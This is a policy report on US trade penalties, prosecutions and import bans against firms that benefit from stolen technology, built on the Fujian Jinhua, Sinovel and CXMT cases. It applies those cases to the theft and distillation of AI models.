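# Trade penalties against firms that profit from stolen technology

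## Who profits from stolen technology, and what can be done to them

A trade penalty for technology theft restricts what a firm can buy, sell or own across borders because the firm used stolen technology. In the United States, officials can cut a foreign firm off from American suppliers, turn its products away at the border or freeze its assets. Prosecutors can also charge the firm, and the company that lost the technology can sue it. Any of these measures can apply to a beneficiary, meaning a firm that uses or profits from stolen technology, whether or not it carried out the theft.

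AI models are an awkward case for trade penalties because they cost a great deal to develop, yet a finished model is a set of files that a thief can copy. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a 2026 memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic alone have spent over $18 billion on computing power for research since 2024. Could the threat of a trade penalty make a firm refuse a stolen copy that it would gain a lot from?

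### When technology counts as stolen

Most of the relevant law concerns trade secrets. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), a trade secret is business, scientific or technical information, in any form, that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The information must also have economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. An AI model that a company keeps on guarded servers fits this description fairly easily.

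A firm commits misappropriation, the legal term for this wrong, if it acquires a trade secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means such as theft, bribery, electronic espionage or persuading an employee to break a duty of confidence. A firm also commits it by disclosing or using the secret without the owner's consent while knowing, or having reason to know, that it was improperly obtained. It is lawful to take a rival's product apart to learn how it works, or to invent the same thing independently.

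The knowledge test for using stolen technology applies at the time of use. A firm that bought technology in good faith is therefore safe only until it has good reason to suspect the source, and a detailed warning letter from the victim makes it much harder to plead ignorance afterwards.

"Use" also covers more than selling a copy. *Certain Botulinum Toxin Products, Processes for Manufacturing or Relating to Same* (2024) was a dispute over how a competitor to Botox was made, decided by the US International Trade Commission (USITC), the agency that rules on import bans. The USITC drew on a definition of use that includes relying on a secret to speed up research. By that definition, a developer that studied a stolen model to decide how to train its own would have used it, even if it never released the stolen model. Under the same opinion, once the complainant has made a basic case, the accused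 firm must show that it developed its technology independently.

### The thief, the client and the user

In a hypothetical case, Firm A, a foreign company, promises an engineer at an American AI company a job and a large payment for the company's best model. The engineer copies the model onto a drive. Firm A runs it for its own customers and sells a copy to Firm B, which builds it into a customer-service product. The engineer took the secret, Firm A ordered the theft, and Firm B only uses the stolen model.

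A has no good legal defence, because inducing someone to break a duty of secrecy is itself an improper means. Sinovel, a Chinese wind-turbine maker that a US jury convicted in 2018, was in roughly this position. B's case depends on what it knew. If A's price was absurdly low and the model's replies to users identify it by the American company's product name, B arguably had reason to know the technology was stolen.

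How much B must have known depends on the penalty. A civil claim requires only that B had "reason to know", but under the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* section and the trade-secret theft section that follows it, receiving, buying or possessing a secret is a crime only if the recipient knows that someone stole it or took it without authorization. The *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023), or PAIPA, which provides sanctions for serious trade-secret theft, uses the lower standard. It applies to foreign persons who "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" such theft, and it defines "knowingly" to include what a person should have known. B could therefore be sanctioned even if it could not be prosecuted.

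In real cases, the party that takes the technology and the firm that profits from it can be hard to separate. In *Certain Raised Garden Beds and Components Thereof* (Hines, 2023), a USITC judge examined the conduct of two individuals and two companies. Green Giant, a Chinese manufacturer, made metal planters, and Utopban, a Hong Kong company, imported them into the United States. One of the individuals had founded Green Giant, so the alleged taker and the manufacturer were hardly separate parties. The import ban that followed covered planters that either company made, imported or sold using the stolen manufacturing process.

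### Copying a model and copying its answers

Model weights are the numbers that determine how an AI model responds to a user's input. Developers set them through training, at great expense. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable chips can run the model without an account with the owner, and the owner cannot switch the copy off. The holder can also train the model further, for instance to remove its safety restrictions.

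Distillation is training one AI model on the outputs of another. The distiller sends another company's model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers, without ever obtaining the weights. IAPS describes campaigns in which, by Anthropic's count, about 24,000 fraudulent accounts generated over 16 million exchanges with its models. Distillation differs from having the weights in ways that bear on penalties. The owner can close the accounts, and the distiller still needs a model of its own and substantial computing power, which export controls can restrict. The result is also only an approximation of the original model, and IAPS acknowledges that training on another model's answers does not always help.

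Whether distillation is legally theft is unsettled, but politicians tend to treat the two as the same. The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that two members of the House of Representatives introduced in April 2026, lists model weights among the things that "model extraction attacks" can capture. However, its definition of such an attack centers on querying a model. A spy who copied the weights from a server without querying the model would seem to fall outside that definition, though clearly within existing trade-secret law.

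An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download. If the owner publishes the weights, they are no longer secret, and downloading them is not misappropriation. The case is harder when a firm steals weights, modifies them and publishes the result as its own open-weight model. Thousands of companies might then be running stolen technology, most of them with no reason to suspect it, and no penalty on the publisher would recover the copies.

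### Four kinds of penalty

The table shows the US measures that a beneficiary might face. The Entity List, in the first row, is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US-controlled goods, software and technology, which officials usually refuse. Section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930 lets the USITC act against unfair methods of competition in imports.

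| Penalty | Who decides | Standard of proof | How long it takes | What the firm loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of suppliers (Entity List) | A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes with the Treasury | Reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the firm's activities are contrary to US security or foreign policy interests | A vote within 30 days of a formal proposal, unless the members all agree to postpone | Goods, software and technology under US export control |
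| Criminal and civil judgments | A federal court, often with a jury | Criminal: beyond reasonable doubt. Civil: more likely than not | Often years | Criminal: a fine of up to three times the secret's value to the firm, or a fixed sum if that is greater. Civil: damages, and sometimes the right to go on using the secret |
| Import bans (Section 337) | The USITC, after a hearing before a judge; the US Trade Representative can disapprove the order | More likely than not, including injury to US industry or trade | About 16 months on average | US sales of the products that resulted from the misappropriation |
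| Blocking sanctions (PAIPA and other sanctions powers) | The President, or officials acting for the President | A finding by the government, which courts review with great deference | No fixed timetable | Assets within US reach, and dealings with US persons |

The penalties that need the least proof may also be the quickest, and they are far from the mildest. The test for adding a firm to the Entity List is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). The facts must point to activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, so officials don't have to prove theft, and stolen technology is only one possible ground among many. Getting off the list is harder than getting on, because *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a regulation of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a majority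 vote to add a firm and a unanimous vote to remove it. The procedure's 30-day clock starts only when the chair circulates a proposal, and officials may spend much longer than that assembling the facts.

Blocking sanctions give the firm even less say beforehand. The government does not have to hold a hearing or resolve a challenge by any deadline, according to the Brennan Center for Justice's *Checking the President's Sanctions Powers*. In an appeal ruling that FindLaw reproduces, judges applied a "highly deferential standard" and upheld the Treasury's refusal to lift sanctions on a man who denied laundering money. Under PAIPA, the President must impose at least five of twelve sanctions, one of which is the Entity List, on a firm that the government has identified, but can waive them in the national interest. Despite the low standard of proof, the first PAIPA designations came in February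 2026, more than three years after the law took effect, according to Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*.

Courts demand the most evidence, and their judgments may be worth little against a firm with no US presence. Schmidtlein, Gosma and Kim (2026), in *Why the International Trade Commission Might Be the Best Forum to Enforce*, give the example of an employee who moves abroad to join a foreign competitor and reveals the former employer's secrets. The former employer may struggle to bring a claim because the disclosure and use happened outside the country, and may then struggle to collect any damages.

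They recommend the USITC instead. They are lawyers who handle such disputes, and one of them used to chair the agency, but the advantage they describe is real. A Section 337 order applies to the goods, so the agency can ban a product even if its maker is out of reach. USITC's *Understanding Investigations Of Intellectual Property Infringement And Other Unfair Practices* explains that a complainant in a trade-secret case, unlike one in a patent case, must also show harm or threatened harm to a US industry or to US trade. Cases decided on the merits in fiscal 2025 took 16.3 months on average, and the slowest took 30.8, according to USITC's *Average Length of Investigations by Fiscal Year, Completion Time (in Months)* (2026).

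A bigger problem with import bans for AI is that Section 337 covers only imported "articles". In ClearCorrect v. ITC (2015), the federal appeals court that reviews USITC decisions held that the word means material things, not digital files sent electronically. A firm that ran a stolen model on servers abroad and sold its answers to Americans over the internet would import nothing that customs officers could stop.

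### What a penalty is for

A penalty can serve at least three purposes. Deterrence prevents an act by convincing potential offenders that they would likely lose more than they gain. Compensation pays the victim for the loss. Incapacitation removes a firm's ability to profit from what it took.

Civil damages are the only measure in the table designed to compensate the victim. Schmidtlein and colleagues acknowledge that the USITC cannot award money, although a ban may push the other side to settle. None of PAIPA's twelve sanctions compensates the victim. A company that mainly wants to recover its losses therefore has little reason to lobby for a listing, while a government worried about a rival's weapons programme may not care whether the victim is compensated.

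Deterrence depends on what the firm expects to happen to it, and a firm can expect little punishment even when the maximum penalty is heavy. If a stolen model is worth $1 billion to a firm, mostly in research it no longer has to do, the criminal fine can reach $3 billion. A firm that cared only about money and feared only that fine would still take the model if it put its chance of paying below one in three. For a foreign firm with no assets in the United States, the chance is probably lower than that.

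IAPS similarly argues that Chinese developers went ahead with distillation because the expected consequences were trivial next to the value of what they extracted. That is plausible, but IAPS infers it from what the firms did and offers no direct evidence of how they weighed the risk. Those firms were also breaking terms of service, which is less serious than buying stolen weights.

Whether a penalty incapacitates a firm depends on what the firm needs, not on what it believes. According to the companies' own figures, cited by Hines, the US market made up around 85% of Green Giant's business and 71% of Utopban's when they answered the complaint in the planter case. An import ban takes away most of the profit from theft for firms like these, but it would do almost nothing to an AI developer whose customers are all in China. Cutting off chip supplies would hurt that developer more, but it could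 still run the stolen weights on the chips it already had, so the penalty would only limit its growth. A factory that cannot start production without American machines is far more vulnerable, which is why the Commerce Department's listing of the Chinese memory-chip maker Fujian Jinhua in 2018 did so much damage.

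## Cutting off a firm's suppliers: the Entity List and Fujian Jinhua

In 2018 Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned company in south-eastern China, was about to start mass-producing DRAM, the chips that computers and phones use as working memory. The US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List that October, and its American suppliers left on the first day. In 2024 a US court acquitted it of stealing DRAM technology. The listing did Jinhua great harm, but it is much harder to establish whether it deterred other firms from using stolen technology.

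### How a firm gets onto the list

A listing starts with a proposal to the End-User Review Committee, the interagency group that controls the list. BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* gives examples of conduct that counts as contrary to US security or foreign policy interests, including support for terrorism, some kinds of arms production, and obstructing American officials' checks on how a buyer is using US goods. Stealing technology isn't among them, but the examples aren't exhaustive, so officials can list a firm over a theft if they can present the consequences as a security or foreign policy problem.

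A firm can be added to the list for a "significant risk" of such conduct, even if it has not done anything yet. Under the same regulation, that risk can come from circumstances outside the firm's control, such as a host government that keeps refusing inspections.

If the vote goes against the firm, its entry on the list sets two terms. The licence requirement determines which goods, software and technology suppliers may not send to the firm without permission. The review policy determines how officials will treat requests for that permission. Jinhua got the harshest version of both. The Federal Register's *Addition of an Entity to the Entity List* (2018) required suppliers to get a licence for everything under US export control, set a presumption that officials would deny requests, and ruled out all the usual exemptions.

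Officials don't have to warn a firm or invite comments before adding it to the Entity List. A Commerce official signed the Jinhua notice on 25 October 2018, and it took effect five days later. Goods already on their way to a port could continue to China, but all other shipments had to stop.

### Goods made outside the United States

A firm that loses its American suppliers will look for foreign ones, so the list's power depends on how far US export controls reach abroad. These controls cover American goods anywhere in the world and some foreign goods that contain enough American parts or were made with American technology. For certain firms, the committee adds a footnote to the entry that extends the controls to more foreign goods.

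Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, shows how much the extension can matter. The Commerce Department listed it in May 2019, but its revenue still rose in 2020, to 891 billion yuan, according to its annual reports. During 2020 the department extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology. Revenue fell 29% in 2021, to 637 billion yuan. Part of that drop came from Huawei's sale of its Honor phone brand, which it made in response to its shortage of chips.

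Jinhua's entry has carried a footnote of this kind since December 2024. It applies to specified chipmaking equipment from abroad, but largely exempts equipment that companies from certain allied countries ship from home. Those countries include Japan and the Netherlands, which have some of the most important makers of chip equipment. McGuire (2025), in testimony for a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing, complained that advanced Chinese plants still had access to essential allied tools, components and servicing. McGuire proposed restricting the equipment for all of China, because lists of individual firms could not keep up. That might slow an industry more effectively, but it would no longer punish theft, since innocent firms would lose the equipment too.

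### Affiliates and the suspended 50 percent rule

A listing has traditionally covered only the company it names, so a listed firm could get around it by buying through a subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS tried to close this gap with the Affiliates Rule. As BIS (2025) describes it, the same restrictions automatically apply to any company that is at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed firms. The rule adds their stakes together, so it would cover a company owned 30 percent by one listed firm and 20 percent by another.

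The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension through 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between the United States and China.

For now, a supplier can often sell to an unlisted subsidiary of a listed firm without a licence, as long as the listed firm is not a party to the deal. BIS can still intervene case by case by telling a supplier that a particular buyer looks like a front. A firm considering whether to use stolen technology might reasonably conclude that some supplies would still get through after a listing, and that Washington might relax the rules in exchange for other concessions from Beijing.

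### Getting off the list

A listed firm can write to the committee's chair and ask for removal. BIS estimates that the request takes 15 hours to prepare. The committee may remove a firm that has stopped the activity that led to its listing and is unlikely to resume it, or that no longer poses a significant risk, but every member has to agree.

Arnold & Porter's *U.S. Department of Commerce Officially Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule* (2025) reports that BIS removed several entities under the China heading from the list the same week it suspended the rule. But an acquittal doesn't entitle a firm to removal, because the committee can list a firm without finding that it committed a crime.

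### The UMC deal and the Micron files

Micron is the only American company that makes DRAM. The Department of Justice's *PRC State-Owned Company, Taiwan Company, and Three Individuals Charged With Economic Espionage* (2018) describes how prosecutors believed Micron's technology had reached Jinhua. Stephen Chen, the president of a Micron subsidiary in Taiwan, resigned in July 2015 and almost immediately joined United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese company that makes chips to its customers' designs. At UMC, Chen arranged a deal with Jinhua, which the Chinese government had set up in February 2016 solely to produce DRAM. Jinhua would provide the money, and UMC would transfer technology that the two companies would share.

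Huxiu's *长鑫“同辈”，福建晋华的命运令人唏嘘* (2026), a Chinese commentary on Jinhua's fortunes, dates the agreement to May 2016. Construction began that July. The first phase was to cost about 37 billion yuan (nearly $6 billion), begin production in 2018 and process 60,000 wafers a month. A wafer is a silicon disc on which a plant makes many chips at once.

Prosecutors alleged that Chen recruited Micron employees to UMC and that two of them, J.T. Ho and Kenny Wang, brought Micron's secrets with them. Wang allegedly downloaded more than 900 confidential files before leaving. Chen later became president of Jinhua and took charge of its DRAM plant. According to prosecutors, people at UMC took the files, and Jinhua, UMC's client, paid for the result. Jinhua denied wrongdoing throughout.

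Micron sued both companies in 2017. They responded by suing Micron in China for patent infringement, and in July 2018 a Chinese court ordered Micron's subsidiaries there to stop selling some of its products.

### The listing of October 2018

The US government justified the listing mainly on competitive grounds. According to the Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018), Jinhua was close to completing a large amount of DRAM capacity, which threatened the long-term survival of the American companies that supply memory chips for US military systems. The announcement hinted at theft only by referring to "the likely U.S.-origin technology". The formal notice mentions neither Micron nor trade secrets.

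A grand jury had secretly indicted Jinhua, UMC and three individuals on 27 September, about a month before the listing, and the Justice Department made the charges public on 1 November. Commerce therefore probably had more evidence than a complaint from Micron. But a grand jury hears only the prosecution's side and needs only probable cause to indict, so nobody had tested the evidence against Jinhua when Commerce listed the firm.

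According to Huxiu, the American companies' staff left the plant on the first day. They stopped installing machines and helping with production, and the equipment Jinhua was still waiting for did not arrive. Lam Research and Applied Materials, two of the largest makers of chip equipment, ended technical support and cut off telephone and email contact. So did IBM, which supplied the software that ran the production line. UMC suspended its work two days later, so Jinhua also lost its process engineers.

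The listing was especially destructive because it came in October 2018, when Jinhua had spent most of the money and had no output. Jinhua would have lost less a year or two earlier, when it had built less, and a few years later it might have had working machines and engineers who could maintain them.

A thief who obtains an AI model's weights skips this stage, because no supplier has to send engineers to get a finished model working.

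### A guilty plea and an acquittal

The criminal case took more than five years and ended differently for the two companies. UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in October 2020, paid a $60 million fine and agreed to help prosecutors against Jinhua. The fine was about 1% of UMC's 2020 revenue of roughly $6 billion. The Justice Department had originally put the maximum at more than $20 billion for each company. UMC settled with Micron in 2021 for an undisclosed sum.

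Jinhua went to trial. In late 2023 it reached its own settlement with Micron, and both sides withdrew their lawsuits worldwide. In February 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that prosecutors had not proved their case and acquitted the company. UMC's plea establishes that a theft took place, but no court has found that Jinhua took part in it or knew about it.

Jinhua stayed on the list after its acquittal. Ten months later, BIS's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) made Jinhua's entry stricter by adding the footnote on foreign equipment. The committee wanted to stop Jinhua and six other Chinese entities from getting foreign equipment that could help them make advanced chips. It cited risks of diversion and military modernization, so the reason was again something other than theft. Jinhua still appears to be on the list.

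A penalty that stays in place after an acquittal weakens deterrence, though it may appeal to an official who wants to stop a rival. The threat of a listing discourages theft only if a firm that steals is more likely to be listed than one that doesn't. Both official reasons for restricting Jinhua, its threat to American suppliers and its possible role in advanced chipmaking, would apply equally to a Chinese company that had invented everything itself.

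### What Jinhua lost

Jinhua survived and went on to make DRAM chips. *JHICC CA4S8G16V 25nm 8Gb DDR4 DRAM Array Process Analysis* (2025) describes a Jinhua chip that analysts at TechInsights took apart. It is an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip, a type first sold in 2014, and Jinhua made it with a 25-nanometre process, well behind those of the leading manufacturers. Huxiu puts the plant's current output at 40,000 wafers a month and says that Jinhua planned to reach 60,000 during 2026, though these figures come from a single commentary and should be treated with some caution. If they are right, Jinhua will reach its original target about eight years late.

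One way to estimate how much of the delay the listing caused is to compare Jinhua with ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), another Chinese DRAM maker. CXMT also started in 2016, with the same aim and similar state support, but has never been on the Entity List. TweakTown's *China's CXMT is on track to nearly match Micron's DRAM production capacity* gives the research firm Citrini's estimates of CXMT's capacity.

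| | Fujian Jinhua | CXMT |
|---|---|---|
| Project began | 2016 | 2016 |
| Main outside source of technology | UMC | Patents and licences from the former German chipmaker Qimonda |
| Entity List | Since October 2018 | Not listed |
| Wafers a month, 2020 | Project stalled | About 40,000 |
| Wafers a month, 2026 | About 40,000, with 60,000 planned | About 350,000 by the end of the year |

The listing probably doesn't explain the whole gap. I-Connect007's *Major Chinese Memory Companies Arrange Trial Production to Begin in 2H18*, published before the listing, includes a forecast that Jinhua and CXMT (then called Innotron) would together have capacity for 250,000 wafers a month by 2020 or 2021. An equal split would have given CXMT 125,000, but in 2020 it had about a third of that, even though it wasn't listed. Jinhua would very likely have fallen behind schedule too. It also depended on UMC for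 its technology, and UMC might have withdrawn after the indictment even if Commerce had done nothing.

Still, CXMT's later success is a fair indication of what Jinhua missed. Zhang's *Chinese memory chipmaker narrows gap to global top three* (2026) reports that CXMT's share of the world DRAM market reached 10 percent in the second quarter of 2026. TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026) puts its first-half net profit at 77.6 billion yuan, or about $11 billion. Huxiu's *3万亿长鑫，“第四把椅子”能坐多久？* (2026) reports that CXMT was worth 3.28 trillion yuan, well over $400 billion, at the end of its first day on the Shanghai stock exchange in July.

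These gains are recent and owe a lot to a steep rise in memory prices. CXMT lost about 9 billion yuan in 2024 and made its first annual profit in 2025, so Jinhua's plant might well have lost money in most of the years it stood idle. The listing mainly deprived Jinhua of time to learn, and so of the chance to be a large producer when prices rose. A penalty of that kind would worry a government that wanted a national memory industry, but it would have seemed much less serious to anyone considering only the next five years' forecast profits.

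### Whether CXMT took the warning

The listing could hardly have deterred Jinhua, because when the firm signed its agreement with UMC in 2016, it had little reason to expect that a dispute over trade secrets would lose it all its American suppliers. If the case deterred anyone, it would have been the firms that watched it, including CXMT, which had more reason to watch than most.

Some of CXMT's behaviour fits the idea that it learned from Jinhua's listing. At the end of 2019, a little over a year after the listing, it bought some of Qimonda's old DRAM patents and licensed others from a subsidiary of the Canadian company WiLAN. Huxiu's comparison of the two firms cites this care over intellectual property as one reason CXMT escaped Jinhua's fate. However, any company that hoped to sell memory chips abroad would have needed patent licences even without the listing. Patents are also public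 documents, so a licence to use them doesn't show whether a firm is using someone else's secrets.

There is also evidence on the other side. In February 2025 a South Korean court sent a former Samsung manager to prison for leaking DRAM manufacturing technology to CXMT. The manager had moved to CXMT in 2016, before the United States listed Jinhua, so the leak does not show that someone knew of the penalty and stole anyway. But if CXMT was using any of that technology in 2018, the collapse of its closest competitor did not lead it to stop making DRAM.

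CXMT's growth is also weak evidence about whether putting CXMT itself on the Entity List would have worked. The company faces broader US limits on chipmaking equipment, and it is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, though it denies being one. According to TNW's *Chinese memory maker CXMT sues Pentagon to get off US list*, that designation blocks defence contracts without restricting private sales. CXMT has sued anyway, partly because many people see the designation as a step towards the Entity List. The lawsuit suggests that CXMT takes the threat of an Entity List listing seriously, or at least thinks that its investors do.

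Washington has not used the threat very consistently. It listed the AI developer Zhipu in January 2025, but as of June 2026 it had held back planned listings of CXMT, DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms, according to a Reuters report cited in TechNews' *DeepSeek、長鑫存儲逃過一劫？* (2026).

### Why UMC gave way

UMC had far more to lose outside China than Jinhua did. Its shares traded in New York, it had an office in California, it made chips for customers around the world, and its factories needed American equipment. The US never put UMC on the Entity List, but UMC dropped the Jinhua project within days of Jinhua's listing and later pleaded guilty and cooperated with prosecutors. Jinhua fought the charges and kept the plant. It had no foreign customers, and its only owner, the Chinese state, wanted DRAM for strategic reasons.

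Trade penalties do not reliably deter even firms with foreign business. UMC was just as exposed to them in 2015 and 2016, when its new employees brought Micron's files with them, and the theft still happened. The exposure began to matter once American officials had shown what they were prepared to do. Some of UMC's retreat may also have been legal compliance, since passing US-controlled technology to Jinhua now required a licence that UMC would almost certainly not have received.

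If an AI model were stolen, the firms most like UMC would be cloud companies and multinational software businesses that might host the model or build it into a product. Threatening these firms could deny the thief a large part of the market. A state-backed developer that served only Chinese customers would be closer to Jinhua, and a government would have to rely on weakening it.

### What the penalty cost Micron and other American firms

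Punishing a theft may also hurt the victim. Micron's first loss was the Chinese court order of July 2018, which came before the listing and in response to Micron's own lawsuit. A much larger loss followed in May 2023, when China's internet regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying Micron's products, saying they had failed a security review. Micron estimated that about half of its sales to customers based in mainland China and Hong Kong were at risk, equal to a low-double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron would stop supplying chips for servers in Chinese data centres because that business had never recovered.

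The Jinhua case explains at most part of this. By 2023 the United States had imposed sweeping controls on chip exports to China, and most observers took the ban on Micron as retaliation for those controls. Micron was a convenient target because Chinese buyers could turn to Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea, and increasingly to CXMT. Micron settled with Jinhua seven months after the ban, while it was trying to repair its position in China. The timing suggests the ban gave Micron a reason to drop the dispute, although neither company has said so.

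Suppliers lose business too. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, studied how share prices and business relationships changed at American companies whose Chinese customers became subject to US export controls. The affected suppliers together lost about $130 billion in market value, and their profitability, employment and bank borrowing fell. They did not replace the lost customers with new ones in the United States or in friendly countries. They also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not under any restriction. This is bad for deterrence, as is Jinhua's continued listing after its acquittal, because a Chinese firm that has done nothing wrong may lose its American suppliers anyway.

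Listed firms may respond by spending more to replace what they can no longer buy. Huawei was listed in 2019, and its annual reports show that research spending rose from 132 billion yuan that year to 143 billion in 2021, even though revenue fell by more than a quarter. By 2024 research spending was 180 billion yuan, and revenue had recovered to 862 billion, slightly above its 2019 level. Huawei is unusually large and has strong government support, so a smaller firm might have shrunk instead. But the figures suggest that a listing can weaken a firm for several years and still leave it less dependent on the suppliers whose loss made the penalty effective.

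## Fining and suing the firm: Sinovel and later cases

A US court can make a firm pay for technology it stole, but only after someone has proved the theft, and payment may take years. Sinovel, the Chinese wind-turbine maker, paid about $60 million for a theft that, a judge found, cost its American supplier more than $550 million. Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, had paid Motorola $258 million by January 2026 and also owes a criminal fine. Hytera probably paid more because it had more to lose outside China.

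### What prosecutors must prove

Most cases against companies under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 use section 1832 of the US criminal code, which covers commercial theft. Prosecutors must prove that the company knowingly took, copied, bought or received a trade secret without permission, that it intended to benefit someone other than the owner, and that it intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner. The secret must also relate to a product or service sold across state or national borders. Section 1831 carries heavier penalties. It doesn't require harm to the owner, but the company must have intended or known that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls.

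A company can only know or intend things through its people. Duane Morris' *Three Lessons from the Conviction of Sinovel Wind Group* (2018) explains that a company is guilty of crimes its employees commit on its behalf and within the scope of their authority. Prosecutors charged two Sinovel employees, a deputy research director and a technology manager. An AI developer could therefore face charges if a few of its engineers trained a product on stolen weights, even without the board's knowledge.

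Conspiracy is easier to prove than theft because the crime is the agreement itself. In its *Plea Agreement* with the Department of Justice, Hytera admitted that its employees knew or reasonably believed that some of what they agreed to steal was secret and valuable. Hytera kept the right to argue at sentencing that none of the material was a trade secret. By the same logic, a firm that agreed to buy stolen model weights and received a worthless file might still be guilty of conspiracy.

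The Act applies to conduct abroad if the offender is American or if "an act in furtherance of the offense" took place in the United States. Copying files from an American server would normally be enough to charge the thief. A firm that bought the files later and used them only in China could argue that it had done nothing on US soil.

### Getting a foreign company into court

Prosecutors must also formally deliver the summons to the company. Until 2016, the federal rules required them to mail a copy to an address in the United States as well, and some foreign companies had none. Orrick, a law firm, warned in 2013 that defendants were using such rules to stall trade-secret prosecutions indefinitely.

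Chief Judge Wood recounts in a July 2015 appeal ruling that prosecutors delivered Sinovel's summons to the Texas office of a wholly owned subsidiary. Sinovel asked the trial court to throw out the service and appealed when it refused. McDermott Will & Emery's *Motion to Quash Service Is Not a Collateral Order* explains that the appeals court would not hear the challenge before the end of the case. Kinnaird, O'Brien and colleagues point out that this left open whether serving a subsidiary was enough. The argument delayed the case by two years but did not end it.

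A rule change in December 2016 closed most of the gap by allowing prosecutors to serve a foreign organisation in any way that gives it notice. But a company can still ignore the notice, and a US court normally cannot try a company on criminal charges if it never appears.

A civil court can rule against an absent defendant, but civil plaintiffs face stricter rules on serving court papers. Morrison Foerster's *Seventh Circuit Joins Second Circuit* (2026) reports a ruling that an international treaty forbids serving defendants in mainland China by email. A plaintiff usually has to send the papers through the Chinese authorities, which can take a year or more.

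### The theft from AMSC

AMSC, formerly American Superconductor, supplied Sinovel with electrical components and software that control how a turbine feeds power into the grid. According to the Department of Justice's *Sinovel Corporation and Three Individuals Charged in Wisconsin*, by March 2011 Sinovel owed AMSC more than $100 million for past deliveries and had contracted to buy over $700 million more.

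Two Sinovel employees recruited Dejan Karabasevic, who ran automation engineering at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary. On 7 March 2011, Karabasevic secretly downloaded the source code for AMSC's turbine software from a company computer in Wisconsin. Sinovel could then install the software in its turbines and stop honouring its contracts with AMSC. AMSC lost more than $1 billion in share value and almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce.

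Sinovel, however, said in a stock exchange filing quoted in Caixin Global's *Major Chinese Wind Power Firm Convicted of Stealing Trade Secrets* that it had asked to end the contracts because AMSC's products did not meet the agreed requirements. That might have been a defence to a claim for unpaid bills, but not to copying the code.

Sinovel also put the stolen software into several turbines in Massachusetts, whose American builders and operators helped with the investigation. The Department of Justice's *Chinese Company Sinovel Wind Group Convicted of Theft of Trade Secrets* reports that a jury convicted Sinovel of conspiracy, trade-secret theft and wire fraud in January 2018, after an 11-day trial. Prosecutors had brought the charges in June 2013. None of the three individuals stood trial in the United States, although an Austrian court had jailed Karabasevic in 2011.

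### Why the fine was only $1.5 million

In July 2018 the judge fined Sinovel $1.5 million, which the Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group for Theft* describes as the most the law allowed. Before sentencing, Duane Morris had thought the fines could exceed $1 billion. That was reasonable, since the department had said in 2013 that each count carried a fine of up to twice the alleged loss of more than $800 million.

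The announcement does not explain the low maximum. The most likely reason is that the jury never put a figure on the loss. A general federal law on fines lets a court fine an offender up to twice what it gained or the victim lost. But the Supreme Court held in *Southern Union v. United States* (2012) that a jury, not a judge, must find any fact that raises the maximum fine. The judge made the finding of more than $550 million at sentencing, and the department's account of the verdict mentions no figure from the jury. Without one, the maximum for an organisation is usually $500,000 per felony, which would come to exactly $1.5 million for Sinovel's three convictions.

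However, section 1832 had its own ceiling of $5 million for organisations at the time of the theft, so the two trade-secret counts ought to have allowed a larger fine. Prosecutors may also have had less reason to press for a large fine after AMSC reached a settlement three days before the sentencing.

AU Optronics, a Taiwanese maker of display panels, went to trial in the United States for price-fixing. According to Skadden's *AU Optronics Fined $500 Million in Closely Watched Criminal Price-Fixing Trial* (2012), the jury's finding on the gain from the conspiracy would have permitted a fine of up to $1 billion, and the judge imposed $500 million.

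Congress set the current maximum fine in 2016, too late to affect Sinovel. It is $5 million or three times the secret's value to the offender, whichever is greater. Prosecutors would probably still have to prove that value to a jury. For a stolen AI model, that would mean calling experts to estimate what the firm would have spent to train a comparable model itself.

### What Sinovel paid

Sinovel had to pay $59.85 million in total: the $1.5 million fine, $57.5 million to AMSC and $850,000 to other victims. That is about 7.5 percent of the $800 million in contracts and unpaid bills, and 11 percent of the $550 million loss. Sinovel also had the use of the money for seven years, so at an interest rate of 5 percent, the payments were worth only about $43 million in 2011, or a little over 5 percent of the $800 million.

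The contract figure overstates both AMSC's loss and Sinovel's gain, because AMSC would have had to pay to make the components and Sinovel still had to buy components from someone else. Assuming a 40 percent margin after production costs, AMSC would have lost $280 million on the $700 million in future orders. Adding the $100 million in unpaid deliveries brings the loss to $380 million, and Sinovel's payments would be about 16 percent of that. The $1 billion fall in share value is also not a good measure of the theft, because much of it came in April 2011, when investors learned that AMSC's largest customer was refusing deliveries.

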